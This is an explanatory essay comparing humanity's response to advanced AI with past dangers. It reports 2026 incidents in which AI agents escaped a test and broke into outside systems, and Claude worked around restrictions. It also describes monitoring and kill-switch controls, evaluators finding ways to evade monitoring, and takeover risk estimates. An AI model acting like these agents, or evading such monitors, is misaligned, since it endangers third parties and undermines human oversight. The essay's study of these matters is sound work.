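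Economic data so far support them. Todd found that AI had not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters had expected. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they tested AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Much of the progress Todd scored was on tests with checkable answers, so he and Kapoor could both be right.

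But slow adoption is reassuring about only some dangers. It delays harm that comes from people using AI, such as lost jobs, because employers have to reorganise their work first. It delays AI research much less, because AI companies adopt their own tools immediately. A system trying to seize power wouldn't wait for a regulator's approval either, but it would still need control of computers, factories or armed forces, and people can make those harder to take over. This is partly why Kapoor and colleagues want more spending on resilience, which they call the most neglected defence.

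Even sceptics no longer rule out a fast danger. In a debate hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would make AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. AI would be a slow-moving danger by Adams' standard on Erdil's timeline, but not on Kokotajlo's. A government can't know who is right, and even a 20% chance of having two years or less is a reason to prepare for the shorter period.

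### Visibility

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two actors sat with the student and pretended not to care, only 10% did. In five of eight groups of three real students, no one reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Each student looked at the others to judge whether there was an emergency, but the others were also trying to look calm.

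In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this experiment to argue that people will not agree in time that AGI is close. He points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. It works because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else does, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that AI would produce plenty of warning signs but no signal that everyone would recognize together.

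His first reason is that even leading experts often don't know how close they are to a breakthrough. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one.

People can also always dispute the signs, because they can respond to any achievement by saying that the task was easier than they had thought. They once believed a computer would need something like general intelligence to win at chess. When Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, they mostly concluded that chess didn't require it.

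Yudkowsky also doubted that confident predictions of slow progress rested on any real model. At a conference where well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely couldn't do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers, one of which was unloading a dishwasher without breaking the dishes.

He has been partly right, since well-informed people can look at the same evidence and still disagree about whether there is a danger. The AI Futures Project published its update on 10 November 2026, the same day that Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation built on the view that institutions will set the pace. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that after METR's report, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel began to expect superintelligence by 2030, but many people remained sceptical.

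But Yudkowsky also expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep mocking the fear of extinction until almost the end. Instead, in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People in the field can now worry openly without looking foolish, although no alarm went off. Katja Grace, who had studied Szilárd and Asilomar, objected in 2021 that people often act on mounting evidence, as the ozone negotiators did, without waiting for an alarm.

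Many of the warning signs are now public, too. Developers and outside evaluators publish cases in which AI systems have cheated, deceived people or got around restrictions, and newspapers report them. In that sense AI is more visible than leaded petrol was for its first forty years, when the industry ran nearly all the research. The public still depends heavily on AI companies to disclose what happens internally.

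People can see an AI misbehave and still disagree about what it means. A company can treat each case as a fault to repair, and the repair may work on that system. A commenter on LessWrong warned in 2013 that this could create false confidence. Rewards, punishments, trade and laws may be enough to control AI that is about as capable as a person but fail against something far more capable. After years of success with weaker systems, leaders would then believe the problem was under control.

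Paul Christiano, an American researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, agrees with Yudkowsky on this point, though they disagree about much else. He doubted that there would be a strong consensus on the danger before AI systems posed a meaningful risk of catastrophe every year. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote that even with a consensus, the world might respond in a "totally unproductive way". In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to the challenge of a new problem with very high stakes, but Covid-19 made him less confident.

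### Lessons from Covid-19

Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had drawn similar lessons in May 2020. Some of her colleagues hoped that if AI improved gradually, people would have time to learn from smaller problems. The pandemic made her doubt this for three reasons:

1. People had a chance to learn from earlier outbreaks such as SARS, but mostly only the countries that had suffered badly did so.
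2. The warning signs were clear by January 2020, but most governments waited, partly because people find exponential growth hard to grasp.
3. Experts and politicians disagreed for weeks about how serious the disease was, which made expensive measures hard to justify.

AI forecasting has since lent some support to the second lesson. Todd admits he had not fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% on a test is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. A system that scores 2% may be only a few doublings from the top score, even though it looks useless.

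Agreement should be harder to reach on AI than it was on Covid-19. By March 2020 doctors could point to full hospitals in Italy, whereas nobody can point to a country that has lost control to AI. But Krakovna wrote before the Covid-19 vaccines, which showed how fast scientists and governments can work once they are frightened. That success is a reason for optimism about AI only if people get frightened before the first AI catastrophe, or can recover from it.

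### Incentives

The best-known argument that leaders will handle AI well is almost as old as Adams' remark about it. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, set it out in 2013 and credited its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. Neither of them fully endorsed it. It has three steps:

1. AI will probably give visible signals before it becomes dangerous. Progress in fields such as vision, speech and games had mostly been smooth, and people would notice as machines matched humans at one task after another.
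2. If leaders see the signals, they will probably take safety measures. They had done so for asteroids, and selfishness favours action on AI more than it does on climate change, because a disaster would kill the leaders and their families too.
3. The measures will probably be enough. Leaders can find good advice by simple methods, such as asking Nobel laureates. Early AI systems can help to make later ones safe, and countries can overcome an arms race.

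Muehlhauser was not much comforted, because he thought there was more than a 10% chance of no visible signals, that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and that any measures they took would probably fall short. A chain of likely steps can be fairly unlikely. If each of three steps has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is only 51%.

The first step has held up well, since AI has improved in public and on hundreds of tests. The dispute about the other two steps is mostly over incentives.

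Rohin Shah, who later joined DeepMind, was more optimistic than Muehlhauser. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he gave about a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe by working against people, even without extra effort from those who worry about the distant future. He expected AI to develop gradually and researchers to fix the faults they found rather than hide them. Nobody wants to build a system that acts against its makers, whereas a coal company can profit from warming that mostly harms other people.

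One reader rejected Muehlhauser's contrast between AI and climate change, arguing that AI developers face the same collective-action problem as countries that cut their emissions, even though the developers' leaders would also die in a catastrophe.

Suppose ten companies are building AI, and each one that continues adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. The leaders of each company value what they gain from continuing at 5, and what they would lose in a catastrophe, including their lives, at 100. A company that stopped alone would give up 5 to reduce its expected loss by 1, so each company continues. If all ten continue, each gains 5 but faces an expected loss of 10, so they would all be better off if they stopped together.

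The result is different if one company causes most of the danger. If its own work added 8 points, its leaders would stop for purely selfish reasons, just as the United States would have gained from cutting its CFCs alone. Shah's optimism therefore applies better to a developer that is far ahead and believes in the danger than to a close race. Leaders may also think that their own systems are safer than their rivals', and so carry on in the belief that they are reducing the risk.

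AI also lacks the incentive that made the ozone treaty attractive to DuPont, which expected to sell the substitutes. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. That money comes from the same systems that people fear. Christiano wrote in 2022 that refraining from building powerful AI would require a kind of international cooperation that has often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller.

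The risk of theft also makes it harder to slow down. Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued in November 2026 that AI companies can't yet protect their systems and methods from spies. If a company paused later because its AI looked dangerous, a rival country could steal its work and get ahead. He wants developers to stop improving their training methods now and fix their security first, which could take six to twelve months. He was speaking for himself, not the board, and acknowledged that few people share his view. But he thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. If he is right, leaders' doubts about the danger may be as big an obstacle as competition.

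### Learning from mistakes

Yudkowsky, among others, thinks the first AI able to overpower humanity will have to be safe on the first attempt, which rules out trial and error. Christiano agrees that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but he thinks researchers can learn beforehand, for example by studying deception in weaker systems and testing whether their methods detect it. He also expects AI to speed up safety research well before it can overpower people.

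His own concern is that nothing forces developers to use what they learn. An aircraft that crashes doesn't sell, so its makers have to find the fault. But an AI system can be useful and profitable even if no one has solved the deeper problem of controlling it. Developers will get feedback on whether customers like a product, but they could keep ignoring the evidence about control until it is too late.

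Better methods are still some way off. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thought that repairing faults and improving how developers grade their systems would help with the next few generations of AI, but he gave no single current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves during the intelligence explosion. He also worried that developers' ways of assessing risk were too immature for them to notice when things started to go wrong.

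The earlier disasters left people able to respond. Governments banned leaded petrol after decades of harm, and even the cod are slowly returning. After an AI takeover, no one could correct the mistake, so recognizing the threat slowly could be fatal.

Most harms from AI are reversible. After a fraud, a cyberattack or a wave of layoffs, people can repair the damage and change the rules. Many sceptics expect only such harms, so they can reasonably rely on trial and error. The argument about reversibility is therefore largely about how likely a takeover is.

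### Why forecasters disagree

In 2023 researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute in the United States tried to find out why experts' estimates of the danger differ so much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes how they recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to spend eight weeks reading, debating and making forecasts.

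The participants estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Two months of argument hardly changed either group's median estimate, which went from 25% to 20% among the worried and from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

The two groups disagreed much less about the longer term. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad outcomes, the medians were 40% and 30%. The groups also had similar expectations for the next few years. The most useful short-term question was whether an independent evaluator would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but knowing the answer would have closed only a small part of the gap.

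They disagreed because they had different general views of how the world changes. The sceptics expected slower change, and thought that killing everybody would be very difficult and that people would have time to respond. Their position is close to Adams' law, though they reached it much more carefully. The study had only 22 participants, none chosen at random, so it can't show what experts in general believe.

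Superforecasters turned out to underestimate how fast AI would improve. In the institute's 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This weakens the sceptics' case for slow change, but it doesn't directly test their view of how people would respond. When the institute checked the tournament's early results in 2025, it found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and how much they feared AI.

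Some of the newest forecasts separate the danger from people's response to it. Lifland and colleagues gave their dates on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows down by much. Christiano saw perhaps a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. He told Patel that the risk of a takeover within a year was about 10%, and "significantly more" if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. The difference between these two takeover estimates reflects how much he expects people to do. He evidently expects them to take some precautions, but not enough to reduce the risk to a level that any regulator would accept in an aircraft or a power station.

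This table compares AI with three earlier dangers. An asterisk marks entries that informed people dispute:

| | Ozone layer | Climate change | Covid-19 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the harm | Decades | Decades | Weeks, after years in which to prepare | Months to decades* |
| Visibility | Cause known early, size uncertain | Good since the 1980s | Danger known, date unknown | Many public signs, no agreement on what they mean* |
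| Who gains from delay | CFC makers, until they had substitutes | Fuel producers and present voters | Governments that save on preparation | Developers and their investors, though they would share the harm* |
| Reward for acting alone | High for the United States | Low for most countries | Fairly high, since a country can protect its own people | Low in a close race, higher for a clear leader* |
| Feedback before the worst | Good measurements | Good, but slow to change policy | Earlier outbreaks | Plenty from weaker systems, which may not apply to stronger ones* |
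| Chance to correct mistakes | Good, over decades | Partial, and some losses are permanent | Good for later waves, none for the dead | Good for most harms, probably none after a takeover* |

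## How companies and governments have responded to AI so far

Enough has happened since 2023 to compare the response to AI with the case histories. The early warnings were about systems that did not exist yet, and companies mostly answered them with promises. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Companies then paused some of their work, let outsiders check it and began to discuss limits. Governments have moved more slowly, and most of their laws require companies to disclose information but don't specify when they must stop.

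### Warnings and incidents

In May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI. That July several companies promised the White House that outsiders would test their models before release. The UK government then advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance and to be ready to pause if they lacked the right safeguards. All of this was voluntary, as were the promises companies made at the summits in Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. OpenAI (2025) published a report on its progress on those promises.

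OpenAI also wrote rules for itself. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the release of any model with a "High" ability to do harm. If the ability is "Critical", safeguards are also required during development, even if the company never plans to release the model. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, *OpenAI*, 2025).

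In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledged in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The rule for Critical models did not help because OpenAI had not yet put any model in that category. It first did so on 1 September, with a model called Astra, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

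Another OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, in June, but the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

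Anthropic disclosed similar trouble in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

These incidents seem to have done little lasting damage, and the companies themselves disclosed many of them. But the public learned of some only months later, and cannot know how many the companies missed.

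### Pauses in training and testing

On 18 August, about six weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had never before paused AI development over safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

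OpenAI used the time to secure its research computers and extend its monitoring. Simple detectors now check every step of a model's output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

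OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has also shown that a model's written reasoning does not always reveal the real reasons for its actions, which limits what the monitoring can catch.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. But staff took two and a half hours to stop the training job, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), apparently much longer than the new August rules allowed.

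OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now trains them without internet access, and a training job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has got online. It also built a central switch that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞 reports. The switch lets OpenAI act faster on a decision to stop a model, but people still have to make that decision for misbehaviour other than getting online.

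During the second pause, OpenAI also delayed a new version of Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI also wants a more formal process for deciding whether to continue training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. A safety case, which nuclear and aviation engineers already use, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as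 rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

By November, the process described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* required a model to pass one safety review before moving from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI can stop training or withhold a model if the evidence is too weak. But under the 2025 framework, the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject their safety advisers' recommendations.

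Commercial pressure continued throughout. Two weeks after announcing the first pause, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra widely but at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In October, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions, it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. One of those actions dated from July, but Anthropic did not know about it when it defended its safeguards in August. Police in Philadelphia complained that the company had taken two months to detect and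 report it.

### Outside evaluators and a dispute over three dismissals

A company that checks its own products has the same conflict of interest that Ethyl and the Canadian fisheries department had. AI companies have begun to reduce it by letting outsiders do some of the checking. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR, the independent evaluator, had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations choose what to publish, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

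Researchers have already used such access to find faults. One researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when their tests began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs of its most capable models.

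Outsiders still depend on staff who will talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. The three also fear that the way OpenAI communicated the firings has discouraged open disagreement about safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

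The public evidence can't settle who is right. A company may have good reason to punish leaks, and safety researchers handle many secrets. But even a justified dismissal can make other employees more cautious about telling an evaluator bad news. OpenAI had also lost its head of ethics and several senior alignment researchers by August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

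### Attempts to agree on limits

A company that pauses alone may only let its rivals catch up. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that rival companies might pause together. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought they might struggle to agree. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for leading companies to slow down. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*.

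 On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company agreed to four steps, which The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* sets out:

1. Monitor what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use.
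2. Have an internal team check that this monitoring works.
3. Hire an outside auditor to check it too.
4. Have an independent committee of its board receive the results.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves.

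The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors will check whether a company's controls work as intended, but the four steps don't let them decide that a model is too dangerous to build.

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further and proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score that is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

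Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work together, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

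Kaplan's objection matters because a limit would protect people less than it appears to if companies could meet it while their models grew more dangerous. Still, the two leading rivals were now arguing about how to measure a limit, a more practical dispute than whether to have one. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, players cooperated much better when they knew exactly what they had to do. Agreeing on a number could help companies in the same way, though they still wouldn't know where the real danger begins.

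### Laws and lawsuits

This table lists the main actions, whether they bind anyone and how long after a warning they came:

| Action | Whom it covers | Binding? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Developers of the largest models | Yes, until January 2025 | 5 months after the 2023 statement |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI, August 2025 | Companies that offer such models in the EU | Yes | 2 years 2 months after the statement |
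| California's SB 53, January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Yes | 2 years 7 months after the statement |
| OpenAI's first training pause, announced August 2026 | OpenAI | No | About 6 weeks after the Hugging Face break-in |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | No | 12 weeks after the break-in |
| Anthropic's suspension of internet access, October 2026 | Anthropic | No | About 3 months after the earliest known incident in July |
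| Embedded evaluators, October and November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Only by agreement | 3 to 4 months after the break-in |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, January 2027 | Large developers | Yes | 3 years 7 months after the statement |

The fastest government action was an executive order by President Joe Biden that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. It was also the easiest to undo. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

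The EU's AI Act is harder to reverse, but lawmakers began work on it in 2021, before most people had heard of the danger from advanced AI. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. Separate rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, were due in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have safety rules.

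In September 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required annual outside audits from 2026. A year later he signed a weaker bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or their superiors. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, so these laws have at least made the company put its commitments in a form that regulators can check.

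New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million. By Todd's figure for July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $1 million about every five minutes, so the fine alone is unlikely to change what they do. Illinois's SB 315 also requires annual independent audits, but only from 2028. The federal government may also try to block state AI laws, since Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge them in court.

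Courts may act on older laws in the meantime. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The case may therefore depend partly on what it means to see a disaster coming, a question Adams left open. OpenAI had planned for models with dangerous abilities, but that doesn't prove it could have foreseen this attack.

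Congress has not passed a comparable law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems that show certain warning signs, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal department for AI. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, covering AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

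OpenAI now urges governments, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, to require AI developers, and companies that run or use their models, to secure their systems. Like DuPont in 1986, a company that expects to bear the cost of safety anyway has a reason to want its competitors to bear it too. The proposal may still be sincere, but this incentive suggests that companies will support rules with similar costs for everyone more readily than a pause that hurts the leader most.

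### The state of international agreement

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system may become. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but it deals mainly with human rights and democracy. Governments have otherwise relied on summit declarations and voluntary reporting. For example, G7 talks led to the scheme in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, under which companies can describe their safety practices. The United States and Britain declined to sign even the non-binding declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025.

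The incidents of 2026 met some of the conditions under which earlier shocks led to treaties. The Medicare breach crossed a border, and its cause was clear. But political interests were not aligned, and AI has no international body with the standing the IAEA had before Chernobyl.

Three and a half years without a treaty is not slow by historical standards. Governments took 13 years to get from Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs to the Montreal Protocol. The comparison is reassuring only if governments have about as much time to act on AI.

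### Quantum-resistant encryption

Preparations for one computer threat have already helped against another. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. Any computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but if the result has many hundreds of digits, ordinary computers can't find the original primes in any useful time. In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, a machine that exploits quantum physics, could find them quickly, but nobody has built one that large yet.

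The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca explained with a simple inequality why people should prepare long before such a machine exists. Let *x* be the number of years that a secret must stay safe, *y* the number of years needed to replace the encryption and *z* the number of years until someone can break it. There is a problem if

*x* + *y* > *z*

because a spy can copy an encrypted message now and read it later. If secrets must last 10 years and the replacement takes 15, people have to start 25 years ahead.

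The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for quantum-resistant replacements in 2016, 22 years after Shor's discovery. Cryptographers then tried to break the candidates, and in 2022 they broke one, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024, and organisations began the long job of switching to them.

AI then turned out to threaten encryption too. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers used an unreleased model to find a much better attack on HAWK, a candidate for another quantum-resistant standard (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). The attack roughly halved HAWK's strength in bits. For a scheme with 128-bit strength, that would cut the work of breaking it from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 quintillion. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Nobody was using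 it yet, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet today. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the algorithms or explain the methods. The companies had told the US government first, and they see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the new quantum-resistant standards, which both companies now plan to finish adopting in the first half of 2027. On 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to adopt those standards faster.

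In Mosca's terms, AI may have shortened *z*, but years of work had already shortened *y*. Without the standards, engineers would have had to design, test and install replacements all at once. The cryptographer Matthew Green said in July that AI could hardly have become good at codebreaking at a better time, provided it doesn't defeat the new methods too (quoted in Willison, 2026).

This is a good example of people acting on a distant warning, but only partly a success for foresight about AI, because cryptographers were preparing for quantum computers. By luck, their work also protects against what AI has found so far. HAWK's failure shows that this protection may not last. HAWK's security depended on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and two of the three 2024 standards depend on other lattice problems.

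### What optimists and pessimists can take from the record

An optimist can point out how quickly AI companies changed course after a concrete incident. Within three months of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had published some of its own failures, delayed a product and accepted expensive monitoring. The makers of leaded petrol disputed the evidence of harm for decades. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's first pause a positive sign. She thought a company should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard, and OpenAI seems to have done that when it held back the new version of Astra.

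A pessimist can answer that OpenAI has had written rules about dangerous models since 2023 but stopped training only after its agents had attacked another company. Its two pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, and Anthropic saw no need to join the first. The Next Web reports that Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but expected market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment to determine how strong it would be and how long it would last.

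The incidents were also relatively easy to respond to, because engineers could see that the agents had misbehaved and could cut off internet access, repair the barriers and restart the work. They don't show how companies would respond to a system that hid its behaviour or one they could no longer shut down. The first audits required by an American state are due in 2028, a year after Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers.
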